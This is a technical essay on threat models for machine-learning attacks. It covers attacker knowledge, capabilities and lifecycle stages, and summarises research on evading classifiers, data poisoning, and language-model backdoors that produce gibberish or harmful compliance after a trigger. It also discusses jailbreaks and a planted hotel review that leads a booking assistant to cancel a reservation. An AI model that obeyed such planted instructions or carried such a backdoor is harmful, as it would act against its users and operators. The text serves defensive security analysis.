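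The item about randomness mattered when Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences, published at a 2018 machine learning conference, whose designers claimed that they withstood white-box attackers. They got round six completely and one partially. One of the six altered each image at random before classifying it, and its designers thought it particularly important that the attacker couldn't know the random choices. Athalye's group gave the attacker only the distribution of those choices. An attack that worked on average over many possible choices reduced the model's accuracy to zero. The label "white-box" alone would not have specified whether the attacker knew the random choices or only their distribution.

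Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report: When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, found the same confusion. In one earlier paper a black-box attacker knew all the model's features, and in another the attacker had only the raw data. Their FAIL model describes an attacker on four dimensions: features, algorithm, instances (the training examples the attacker has) and leverage (the features the attacker can change). The first three roughly match Biggio and Roli's components, with the parameters counted as part of the algorithm. Leverage is a capability, so FAIL covers more than knowledge. Its main advantage is that it can describe an attacker with any amount of each of the four.

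Suciu's group tested this with a known evasion attack on a model that classifies handwritten digits, weakening the attacker on one dimension at a time. The attacker built each altered image using a substitute model, then tried it on the real one. Each row covers 100 attempts.

| Restriction on the attacker | Success on the substitute | Success on the real model |
|---|---|---|
| None (full knowledge) | 80% | 80% |
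| 32% of the features unknown | 67% | 3% |
| 62% of the features unknown | 86% | 7% |
| Substitute has one layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| Only 70% of the training data | 93% | 18% |
| Can alter only 18% of the image | 80% | 4% |

All of these attackers except the first and last are gray-box. Their success rates on the real model ranged from 3% to 18%. The attacker that did best on the substitute model succeeded 99% of the time there but only 10% of the time on the real one.

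Feature secrecy did the most to stop this attack, and Suciu and colleagues consider it a promising defence, but its effect depends on the attack. When they poisoned an image classifier, the attacker succeeded 70% of the time with full knowledge and 63% or 71% with a large part of the features unknown. When they poisoned a detector of malicious Android apps, hiding features cut the success rate from 50% to 12% or less.

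The evasion figures may also overstate how well secrecy protects a model, because they depend on how good the attack was. In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) tested attacks that also rely on substitute models. One succeeded less than 20% of the time on the real model after the usual number of steps, but nearly 80% of the time when it ran for longer, even though the attacker had learned nothing new about the target.

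### Queries and what comes back

NIST defines its black-box category by what an attacker knows, but the category includes attackers who can query the model, and NIST lists query access separately as a capability. For example, suppose two attackers have never seen a model's parameters. One writes malware that must evade a company's detector and can't test it there first. The other has a copy of the detector on their own computer, in protected hardware that hides the parameters but allows unlimited queries. Both are black-box attackers, but only the second can learn from failed attempts.

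The answers also vary in how much they reveal. Suya and colleagues distinguish between models that return only the chosen label, scores for the k most likely labels (top-k), or scores for every label. Suppose an image model is 91% sure that a photograph shows a dog, and 88% sure after a small change. An attacker who sees the scores knows that the change helped, but one who sees only the label gets "dog" both times and can't tell. Suya and colleagues report that with 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks that received all the scores almost always succeeded.

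Some services return more than scores. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) includes explanations among the possible outputs, such as a map of the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every possible next token. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log-probabilities, along with the text. The probabilities can be recovered exactly from their logarithms, so this amounts to top-k scores for every token, and a long reply can contain hundreds of tokens. The number and cost of an attacker's queries are more a matter of capability than of knowledge.

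Suya and colleagues classified 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, published up to 2023, to see which settings researchers had studied. The first of their three axes was feedback, which had the three grades plus a category for attackers who can't query the model at all. The second was how closely the attacker's own data resembles the model's training data (not at all, partly or completely), and the third was whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful substitute. Of the 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations, 12 contained none of the attacks.

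In eight of the empty cells, the attacker has plenty of data, but it resembles the training data only partly or not at all. Suya and colleagues think this may be the most relevant situation in practice, since anyone can gather many vaguely similar images from the internet but few people can obtain a company's own images. They also found only one attack designed for top-k scores, although commercial services commonly return them.

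An empty cell doesn't mean that an attacker in that position is harmless, because attackers can ignore information they have no use for. For example, an attacker who receives top-k scores can still use a label-only attack. Suya and colleagues adapted a strong full-score attack to the setting where only the top score is visible. It easily beat the existing top-k attack, but a label-only attack mostly did better than both. More information should not make an attacker worse off, so the result suggests that nobody had yet worked out how to use the extra scores well.

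Comparisons between attacks can also mislead if they ignore differences in what the attackers know. One paper reported that its new attack needed 1,242 queries on average, against 2,317 for an older one, but only the new attack had access to substitute models, four in all. When Suya and colleagues gave the older attack the same four models, it needed 117 queries.

Their survey covers only image classifiers and attacks on finished models, but later work on a different goal found similar gaps. Oliynyk and colleagues examined 47 papers on copying image classifiers through queries. Few stated a threat model, and some of those described experiments that didn't match it, so Oliynyk's group had to infer most of the attackers' knowledge from the experimental set-ups. Some combinations had no studies, and a quarter had only one or two. The group also argued that earlier work had overlooked pretrained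 models, which other people have trained on large amounts of data and published. An attacker who starts from one may benefit from data that resembles the target's without having any.

### An application built on an open-weight model

Suppose a travel company builds a booking assistant on an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters. The company adds a system prompt, a filter that screens incoming messages, and tools for searching and changing bookings. A customer wants the assistant to change somebody else's booking, and has learned from a press release which model it uses.

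| Part of the application | What the customer knows | Place in the tuple |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and weights | Everything, unless the company has trained the model further | f, w |
| Training data | Little | D |
| System prompt | Nothing at first | None |
| Filter | Nothing at first | None |
| Tools and their permissions | What one can guess from using the assistant | None |

The customer has white-box knowledge of the model but close to black-box knowledge of everything around it. For the whole application, NIST's only suitable label is gray-box, which would also fit an attacker in the reverse situation, where the model's weights are secret and the operator publishes the system prompt. However, the customer can study the model for months without sending the company a message, while the other attacker has to learn about the model through the service, where the operator can watch.

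Athalye's itemized list handles this case better, but only if it is extended. It was written for classifiers, so it has no entry for prompts or tools, and it covers query access only when the weights are secret. The customer has the weights but still needs to query the live assistant, because that is the only way to learn how the filter reacts.

NIST's taxonomy for generative AI has sections on the attacker's goals and capabilities but, unlike its taxonomy for predictive AI, none on knowledge. Yet a list of what the attacker knows would help most in an application with so many separate parts. A threat model for the booking assistant could state the attacker's knowledge of each part on a separate line, as the table does.

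### Knowledge changes during an attack

An attacker's position on the knowledge axis may change with the first query. Every answer reveals something about the target, and with enough answers the attacker can train a substitute that behaves much like it. Suya and colleagues point out that model extraction could supply better substitutes for evasion, and that model inversion, which recovers something like the training data, could supply better data. Extraction is thus both an attack in its own right and a way of gaining knowledge for another one. One extraction method needed at least 4 million queries for a model trained on a standard dataset of small images, but the attacker has to extract the model only once and can use the results in every later attack.

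A leak increases attackers' knowledge much faster. If an employee publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them knows w instead of having to estimate it, and the owner can reverse this only by replacing the model. A leaked system prompt is easier to replace, but the new one may be similar enough that the old one still helps attackers.

An image that an attacker crafts to fool a substitute model can also fool the target, without the attacker learning anything about the target's parameters. The attack transfers because the two models make similar mistakes, so the estimate ŵ can describe the target poorly and still be good enough to attack it.

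A threat model should therefore state what the attacker knows at the start and what they could learn through their access. Suya and colleagues classify attackers by their starting knowledge, using the data "initially" available. What the attacker could learn matters more for a service that will answer queries for years.

### Whether to assume full knowledge

The usual argument for testing a system against white-box attackers is that it gives an upper bound on the damage. Let A(K) be the set of attacks open to someone with knowledge K. If K′ contains everything in K and more, then A(K′) contains all of A(K), since the better-informed attacker can ignore the extra knowledge. It follows that

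max success over A(K′) ≥ max success over A(K).

A system that withstands the best white-box attack will also withstand every less informed attacker with the same capabilities, so evaluators can run one test without predicting which details of the system will leak.

Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy knows everything about a cipher except the key, which is short, random and easy to replace. A model's weights make a poor key, because they are expensive to replace and every answer the model gives reveals something about them. Athalye and colleagues similarly think a compelling threat model should grant the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. They also want designers to test against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and plan around it. NIST's white-box category includes such attackers, though the tuple has no component for the defence.

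The bound holds only for the best possible attack, and nobody can be sure of having found it. One defence that Athalye's group studied encoded images in a way that hid useful information from its designers' attack. The model was 80% accurate under that white-box attack, but only 67% accurate on examples transferred from another model. By the inequality above, this can't happen if the white-box attack is the best available. Athalye and colleagues treat such a result as a warning sign, and their own attack reduced the accuracy to 30%.

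Suciu and colleagues object that white-box tests misrepresent the danger. Most security-critical systems use proprietary models, and security companies often combine public features with undisclosed ones, such as a program's reputation score, partly to make attacks harder. An attack that succeeds 80% of the time with full knowledge but 3% of the time without a third of the features poses less risk to a company that can keep those features secret. Overestimating the attacker can also lead to unnecessary defences, some of which, including adversarial training (training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels), make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Suya and colleagues cite research finding that real attackers tend to prefer cheap methods that they can easily automate.

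NIST calls black-box attacks "the most practical" because attackers need no inside knowledge and use the same interfaces as ordinary customers. But anyone who can download an open-weight model has white-box access to it, and may find a white-box attack easier than sending thousands of queries to a service that can block them.

Full knowledge is the better assumption for judging whether a defence works, but an estimate of how likely an attack is must account for what real attackers know. A designer can partly do both by first assuming that the attacker knows everything, then withholding one item at a time, much as Suciu's group did. If attacks on the booking assistant often succeed when the attacker has the system prompt and rarely succeed otherwise, the company is relying on the secrecy of a text that its model reads in every conversation and might repeat to a customer.

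## Attacker capability: control over training data, queries and inputs

An attacker's capability is what they can change or send, which often differs from what they know. Suppose a bank uses a model to detect fraud. A technician with read-only access can study every parameter but alter none. A contractor who labels old transactions may never see the model, but can affect what it learns. NIST has separate axes for capability and knowledge, and adds that an attacker who can't modify the data, code or parameters may still need to read them to mount the strongest attacks.

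NIST lists six capabilities for attacks on predictive AI and four for attacks on generative AI:

| Capability | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or modify training examples | Insert or modify training examples |
| Label limit | No control over the labels of the poisoned examples | Not listed |
| Model control | Plant a trigger in the parameters, or send malicious updates in federated learning | Change the parameters through a fine-tuning service or a published copy |
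| Testing data control | Alter the inputs to a finished model | Not listed |
| Source code control | Modify the learning algorithm's code or the libraries it uses | Not listed |
| Query access | Send inputs and receive labels or scores | Send prompts and receive text |
| Resource control | Not listed | Modify documents or web pages that the model reads while it runs |

In federated learning, many participants train one model together, and each sends a central server updates computed from their own data.

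Testing data control, the ability to change a model's inputs, is easy to confuse with query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. Someone who puts tape on a road sign changes the image a car's camera captures but doesn't see the model's output. Someone who uploads photographs to an online classifier sees each result and can adjust the next photograph. For generative AI, NIST classifies typing a prompt as query access and editing a web page that an assistant will later read as resource control.

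Some attacks need more than one capability. A backdoor attack usually requires control of both training data and test inputs, because the test inputs must contain the trigger. Control of the source code can replace control of the training data, particularly when a company outsources training.

Model control covers both someone who fine-tunes a downloaded open-weight model, changing only their own copy, and someone who publishes an altered model that thousands of companies can then build on. Both can modify parameters, so a threat model should also record how many people will run the altered copy. NIST also includes public fine-tuning services in this category, although their customers upload training examples and the provider's software computes the new parameters. These customers could equally well be classified as having training data control.

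### A restriction among the capabilities

Label limit is an odd capability to list because it describes something the attacker can't do. More knowledge or capability can only add to the attacks available to someone, but label limit takes some away. Ranking attackers by how many listed capabilities they have would therefore put someone who can change training images but not their labels above someone who can change both.

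NIST includes the entry because it matches each class of attack with the capabilities the attack needs, and researchers study clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker can't set the labels, as a separate class. Listing control of examples and control of labels separately would be clearer, and would also cover the bank's contractor, who can change labels but not transactions. NIST's scheme has no entry for this attacker, though label flipping is among the oldest poisoning attacks.

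### Training data: share and count

An attacker has training data control whether they control one training example or half the dataset. Researchers usually describe the difference as a poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker controls, but they can also give the number of poisoned examples.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much training data an outsider could control. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and anyone who wants the images has to download them from those addresses. When a web domain expires, a new owner can put a different image at the old address. For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its about 400 million images.

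The buyer can't change the captions, so NIST's label limit applies to this attacker. Carlini's group worked around it by looking for domains whose images already had suitable captions and which together cost no more than $1,000. They poisoned only their own copy of the dataset, replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total), and trained a model on it to match images with text. They made the model put a chosen image in a wrong class in 60% of attempts, and made a filter classify a chosen image as unsafe for work in more than 90%.

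An attacker may also control data only briefly. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but many text datasets come from snapshots that Wikipedia makes on a predictable schedule. If an attacker edits a page just before the snapshot captures it, the text stays in that snapshot even after editors undo the change. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens in this way. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a dataset commonly used to train language models.

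Whether 0.27% is a lot depends on whether an attack needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of documents. To test this, Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, so that the finished model would write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise. They also varied the amount of data and ran each set-up three times, training 72 models in total.

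The measure of success was perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

The share of poisoned data is s = n × t / N, where n is the number of poisoned documents, t is their average length in tokens and N is the size of the training set in tokens. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The table shows the share this makes up of each model's training data, and how many documents an attacker would need if success required the share that worked on the smallest model.

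| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed at a fixed 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 833 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,917 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,417 |

A taxonomy that records only the percentage of training data an attacker controls can mislead when that percentage is applied to a model of a different size. In the largest model's training data, 0.0035% is 5,417 documents, but 250 are enough to poison it. Those 250 documents are 0.00016% of its data, and the same percentage of the smallest model's data is only 12 documents, although even 100 failed to poison that model. Earlier work had often assumed that the attacker controls 0.1% of the data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that is about 155,000 documents of this length, or about 620 times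 as many as the attack needed, which makes the attack look impractical for most people.

Souly's group found the same pattern when they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model saw, even when the poisoning rate varied from 0.1% to 5%. They also fine-tuned a chatbot to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

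The number of poisoned examples needed isn't fixed either. It rose when many of them arrived in the same training step, perhaps because the model has to learn the behaviour over several steps. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language backdoor.

These results are strong evidence against using percentages alone, but they cover a narrow set of simple behaviours, such as writing gibberish and switching languages. Souly and colleagues say more complicated behaviours may need more data. They didn't test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The largest model they trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, so applying the constant count to larger models is an extrapolation.

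For some other attacks, the share of poisoned data probably does matter. In the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, ten attack emails should do more damage among 1,000 messages than among 100,000, where many more legitimate messages contain the same words. Clean documents hardly ever contain a trigger phrase, so adding more of them doesn't weaken the attack in this way.

Recording the number of poisoned documents, the size of the dataset and the type of attack covers both situations and makes defences easier to assess. If a filter removes a share c of the poisoned documents, the attacker must place 250 / (1 − c) for 250 to survive on average. A filter that catches 90% raises the number to 2,500, and one that catches 99% raises it to 25,000. Making the dataset ten times larger without filtering it may not raise the number.

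### Inputs: the perturbation budget

Research on adversarial examples has mostly limited how much the attacker may change an input. This limit is the perturbation budget. Write an image as a list x of numbers between 0 and 1, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel. The attacker adds a list of changes δ whose size, ‖δ‖ₚ, may not exceed a number ε, and tries to find

the δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε that maximizes L(x + δ, y),

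where y is the correct label and L is the model's loss, which is high when the model gets the label wrong. The subscript p says how to measure size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one number, the ℓ₂ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and ℓ₀ counts how many numbers changed. A common budget is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Digital images usually have 256 brightness levels, so each value may move by up to eight levels.

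The choice of norm has a large effect on which changes are permitted. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Compare a faint change to the whole image with a white sticker on a black part of it:

| Change | Values changed (ℓ₀) | Largest change (ℓ∞) | ℓ₂ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by eight levels | 150,528 | 0.03 | 12.2 |
| White sticker over 1% of the image | 1,505 | 1 | 38.8 |

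The faint change is within the usual budget. The sticker exceeds that budget by a factor of about 32, although it leaves 99% of the image unchanged. An ℓ₀ budget of 2,000 values would allow only the sticker.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that more than fifty papers on defences used essentially the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly drawn image and may change it by at most ε. The justification for this limit was that people shouldn't notice the change. Many of these papers presented their work as improving security.

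Gilmer's group objected that the norms are a poor measure of what people notice, since moving an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible but counts as a large change under any of them. They also argued that attackers seldom need to hide a change from someone comparing it with the original. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to crash could knock over a stop sign or put a bag over it, instead of subtly altering it as in the usual example. This takes no expertise and works against any model. Cars must be able to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs blow down.

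They proposed five classes of attacker, defined by what an input must achieve:

| Class | Starting point | Constraint | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given to the attacker | No person can detect the change | No compelling example found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given to the attacker | The content survives | An illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
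| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | A person would take it for a real input | Someone banned from a building, disguised to get past cameras while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | It carries a certain kind of content or still works | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | None | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

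A video pirate can alter the picture far more than any usual perturbation limit ε allows, because viewers don't mind cropping. Malware authors can rewrite their programs completely, as long as the programs still do the damage. The attacker's starting point also matters, and Gilmer and colleagues connect it to the distinction Barreno's group drew between targeted and indiscriminate spammers.

The budget still has some value as a test. In *Position*, a paper on the state of adversarial machine learning, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe passing it as a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness, and one that lets researchers compare defences by a single number. A model that fails against changes of 8/255 will also fail against an attacker who may do more, since that attacker can make the same small change. Passing the test doesn't show that a model can withstand stickers,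 cropping or a bag over the sign. A designer who uses a budget should therefore treat ε as a test setting and choose one of Gilmer's classes to describe the attacker.

### Inputs to language models

Researchers who study attacks on language models almost always let the attacker write anything. Rando and colleagues explain why it no longer makes sense to limit how much the attacker can change the input. An image classifier's correct answer depends on the input, so replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog isn't an interesting attack, and a rule has to ensure that the altered image still shows a cat. But a developer who never wants a chatbot to give instructions for building a bomb doesn't care what the user typed to get them, so the attacker doesn't have to stay close to an original prompt.

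A condition on the output has replaced the budget. An attack succeeds if the model produces something its developer prohibits, whatever the input. This condition is much harder to apply than a limit on pixels. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and many of these judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. The condition also counts trivial cases as successful attacks, such as asking the model to repeat harmful text the user supplied.

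Studies of language models now let attackers fine-tune the model or delete some of its parameters, which the older rules excluded. Studying such attacks on an image classifier would be pointless, since anyone who can retrain a model can make it inaccurate. With a language model, the attacker wants to extract particular information, and it doesn't matter if the altered copy gets worse at everything else.

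Without a bound on the attacker, a defender learns little from a failed attack, because even after a thousand prompts fail, the next one might work. Rando and colleagues note that people still find stronger attacks than automated methods do. They also present the opposing view, that the field is finally studying real attackers instead of toy ones, and mention that researchers could study limited versions of the problem, such as jailbreaks that can only add a fixed-length prefix. They recommend that scientific work concentrate on well-defined problems like these, while demonstrations of real-world harm don't need to.

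Both sides seem right about different uses. A threat model for a public chatbot has to allow any text, but it can still set numerical limits on the attacker's attempts, message length and hours of skilled work. These limits are less elegant than ε, but real attackers face them.

Resource control often has its own limits. Suppose the travel company's booking assistant reads hotel reviews. Someone who plants instructions in a review must stay within the site's character limit and may need to write something that other guests won't report. In Gilmer's terms this is a non-suspicious input, though the attacker can write it from scratch. If only the model reads the text, the attacker is unconstrained again. Useful measures of this capability are the number of documents the attacker can edit, how often the assistant retrieves them and how long they stay up.

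### Queries: number, price and the cost of being noticed

Query access varies in kind as well as amount. Services differ in what they return, and NIST notes that some also let customers adjust how random the output is or make particular tokens more or less likely. For a given kind of access, most research measures an attack by the number of queries it needs. One early attack that used only the model's chosen label needed more than 100,000 queries to reliably find small adversarial changes to an input, and later attacks have reduced this by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

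Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that the total is the wrong figure for systems that look for bad content. A social network hardly reacts when someone uploads a holiday photo, but it may suspend an account that keeps uploading images its filter rejects. They write the attacker's cost as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

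where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged the number that the classifier labels as bad, c₀ the basic cost of any query and c_flagged the extra cost of a flagged one. What counts is the classifier's decision. A photograph of a puppy that the filter wrongly rejects is a flagged query, and the attacker's final, successful image is not.

One study counted flagged and unflagged queries for six attacks on an image classifier. A query was flagged if the classifier assigned it to the class the attacker wanted to escape. For every attack, about half or more of the queries were flagged. HopSkipJump needed a median of 3,591 queries to reach the usual 8/255 perturbation budget, 1,789 of them flagged. RayS needed 328, with 244 flagged.

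Attackers can reduce the number of flagged queries by making more queries in total. Suppose the classifier's answer changes somewhere among 1,000 steps between an image it accepts and one it flags. Binary search finds this point in about 10 queries, and the classifier flags about half of them. Moving one step at a time from the accepted image may take up to 1,000 queries, but the classifier flags only the last.

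Debenedetti and colleagues used this idea to redesign RayS. The new version made 2.1 to 2.4 times fewer flagged queries but 2.1 to 3.4 times more queries overall. The next table compares the attacks using invented prices of a tenth of a cent per query and, on a service that closes suspicious accounts, 20 cents per flagged query. The last row rounds the new version's results to half the flagged queries of RayS and three times the total queries.

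| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Cost without monitoring | Cost with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 | $3.59 | $361.39 |
| RayS | 328 | 244 | $0.33 | $49.13 |
| Stealthier RayS | 984 | 122 | $0.98 | $25.38 |

The stealthier attack is the better choice only when a flagged query is more than about 5.4 times as bad for the attacker as an ordinary one (656 extra queries divided by 122 fewer flagged ones), so it is the worse choice where nobody monitors queries. For HopSkipJump under the ℓ₂ norm, a stealthier version reduced flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and made 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries. Debenedetti's group thinks this version is worthwhile only when a flagged query is about 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary one, which may be realistic if a flagged query can get the attacker's account closed.

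RayS has also been tested on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original attack made 172 flagged queries for a typical image and a stealthier version made 79. Both needed changes of 32/255, four times the usual budget. People could see these changes, but the images were still recognizable. That would satisfy an uploader, so the attack belongs in Gilmer's content-preserving class.

This cost formula suits evasion better than model extraction. Someone copying a model can send harmless images that contain nothing for the filter to flag, so the owner has to detect the attack from the pattern or volume of queries. At a tenth of a cent each, the 4 million queries that one extraction method needed would cost $4,000, and that expense may be the main obstacle.

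### A capability profile

A threat model can list each capability with an amount, including those the attacker lacks. This is the profile of the attacker whom Carlini and colleagues simulated, who buys expired domains to make a model put one particular image in the wrong class:

| Capability | What this attacker can do | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Replace images on expired domains | 1,000 of about 400 million (0.00025%) |
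| Labels | Choose domains with suitable captions, but not edit the captions | None changed |
| Model and source code | Nothing | None |
| Test inputs | Leave the target image as it is | Budget of zero |
| Queries | Nothing needed | None |
| Money | Buy domains | Up to $1,000 |
| Time | Affect people who download the images while the attacker holds the domains | As long as the attacker pays |

In NIST's terms, this attacker has training data control and label limit. Query monitoring and defences against altered inputs are useless here. Carlini and colleagues recommend that the list's publisher include a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all, so that downloaders can reject replacements. This would reduce the first row to zero at any budget, but downloaders would lose a lot of data. By April 2022, about 175 million images in LAION-400M, more than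 40% of the list, no longer matched the originals, and the group found no evidence that an attacker had changed any of them.

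## Lifecycle stage: when the attacker acts and when the harm appears

An attacker who buys an expired domain to poison an image dataset may do so months before anyone trains a model on the dataset, and the model may not make the mistake the attacker intended until long after its release. Taxonomies classify attacks by lifecycle stage, the phase of building or running the system in which the attacker acts. NIST divides the lifecycle into a training stage, which includes poisoning, and a deployment stage, which includes evasion, model extraction and membership inference.

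Separating attacks during training from attacks after release helps show who can defend a system and how. During training, the developer controls the data, labels and code, and can remove suspicious examples or choose an algorithm that limits how much a few examples can affect the model. After release, the operator can screen inputs, limit queries and watch for odd outputs, but can't easily remove a bad example's influence from a finished model. For example, a hospital that buys a model to read X-rays decides who may submit scans, but it has never seen the training images and can't clean them.

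The stage of an attack is a poorer guide to where the defence should go. Membership inference works through queries to a deployed model, but developers have to apply differential privacy, which limits it, during training. Adversarial training, which protects against evasion, also happens before any attacker sends an input. According to SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, NIST sorts defences against direct prompt injection into pre-training, post-training, evaluation and deployment, although the attack happens only when someone sends a prompt. A developer who left deployment attacks to the operator would miss the first three groups.

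### Finer divisions

Some researchers split what NIST would treat as a single deployment stage. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) separates inference-time attacks, which use crafted queries, from deployment-time attacks, which target updates, configurations and connections to other software. The two categories are hard to keep apart. The survey lists extraction as an inference-time attack and "model extraction through API queries" as a deployment-time attack, and it marks training data extraction under both. The attacker sends the same query at the same moment in either case, so timing cannot separate them.

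Hashemi Natanzi and Tang divide the lifecycle of language model systems into eight stages. Two of these, pretraining and alignment, are parts of training. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of general text, and alignment later trains it to follow instructions and refuse some requests.

| Stage | Example of a weakness | Example of a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Malicious documents from unknown sources | Track where each document came from |
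| Pretraining | Memorized private text, backdoor triggers | Remove duplicates, look for backdoors |
| Alignment | Poisoned instructions, fine-tuning that removes safeguards | Repeat the safety tests after every change |
| Packaging and supply chain | Tampered weights, unsafe loading code | Sign files, load them in an isolated environment |
| Retrieval and memory | Poisoned documents, memories that leak between users | Accept only approved sources, keep users' memories apart |
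| Prompting and inference | Direct prompt injection, jailbreaks | Screen inputs, verify outputs |
| Tool execution | More permissions than the task needs | Restrict permissions, ask a person to approve actions |
| Deployment and maintenance | Insecure updates, no way back to an earlier version | Try updates on a few users first, monitor |

The finer division is useful because the defences differ from row to row. A signature can reveal tampered weights, for example, but a poisoned hotel review needs a different defence, such as a list of approved review sites. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang make the same point about the word "poisoning", which can refer to pretraining data, alignment data, retrieved documents, tool descriptions, memories or monitoring logs.

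Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe the stages as security boundaries as well as steps in time, and the later rows only make sense as boundaries. Pretraining comes before alignment, but retrieval, prompting and tool execution can all happen within a single reply. When a planted review makes the booking assistant cancel a reservation, the text enters through retrieval, the model misreads it during inference and the damage occurs through a tool. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang accept that such an attack touches several stages. An analyst who has to record a single stage in a database needs a rule for choosing one.

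### Access, change and harm

Much of the trouble comes from using one label for three different times: when the attacker gains access to something the system will use, when the system changes, and when the harm appears. The three can be far apart, as these attacks show.

| Attack | Attacker gains access | System changes | Harm shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor through training data | While the developer collects data | During training, in the parameters | When an input contains the trigger, perhaps years after release |
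| Poisoning that destroys accuracy | While the developer collects data | During training, in the parameters | As soon as someone measures accuracy, or when users get bad outputs |
| Planted document in a retrieval store | Whenever the store takes in outside documents, usually after release | When the software adds the document; the parameters stay the same | When a question causes the software to retrieve it |

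The first two attacks have the same access and change times, so a two-stage taxonomy gives them the same label. They pose different problems for the developer, because an ordinary accuracy test can reveal the second before release. The developer then loses a training run, but users are not harmed. NIST notes that the effects of availability attacks typically appear at deployment, whichever stage the attacks start in, and that preventing them during training may be preferable to waiting to detect them in testing or deployment.

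Defenders can intervene between the attacker's first action and the resulting harm. Suppose an attacker buys a domain in January, the developer downloads its images in March, training ends in June and the trigger first appears the following February. The developer could have rejected the replaced images in March by checking hashes, and then had eight months to inspect the finished model before any harm occurred. Suppose instead that someone posts a malicious hotel review at noon, the booking assistant's software indexes it at 12:05 and a customer asks about the hotel at 12:10. Nobody will inspect the store in those five minutes, so the travel company has to screen documents on arrival or limit what the assistant can do after reading one.

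Evasion leaves the model unchanged, and harm follows access almost at once. Model extraction also leaves the system unchanged, but the harm appears somewhere else, such as in a competitor's product, and the owner may never see it. For these attacks, a blank in the "system changes" column means that inspecting the model afterwards will find nothing.

### Backdoors need two stages

A backdoor attacker has to plant the behaviour and later set it off. In BadNets, which NIST credits as the first backdoor poisoning attack, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels on those images to a chosen class. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch in that class. Other researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition, so an attacker can set off the backdoor by wearing them.

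NIST classifies backdoors as poisoning attacks, which it defines as occurring during the training stage, but it also calls them "the only attacks in the literature that require both training and testing data control". The quotation refers to the capabilities an attacker needs; other attacks can also span both stages. For example, NIST describes research on property inference, in which an attacker learns a general fact about the training data, such as the share of records with a sensitive attribute. Researchers found that poisoning the training data first can make the inference more effective. That attacker acts at training and again at deployment, but the second step is an ordinary query that needs no control over anyone else's input.

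The second step of a backdoor attack, supplying the trigger, doesn't always need the attacker either. Only the attacker is likely to type a rare string of characters, but customers will type the name of a hotel chain themselves. One of NIST's examples of targeted poisoning is a model that summarizes text wrongly whenever a query contains a particular word, although a trigger word is what usually distinguishes a backdoor. Recording who supplies the trigger would separate these cases better than the names "backdoor" and "targeted poisoning" do.

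A backdoor attack succeeds only if the attacker plants the backdoor during training and later gets a trigger through to the model, so a defender can stop it at either step. If cleaning the training data prevents half of backdoors and screening inputs catches 80% of triggers, then 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of attacks succeed, assuming the two defences fail independently. They may not, since a trigger that looks like ordinary text could evade both.

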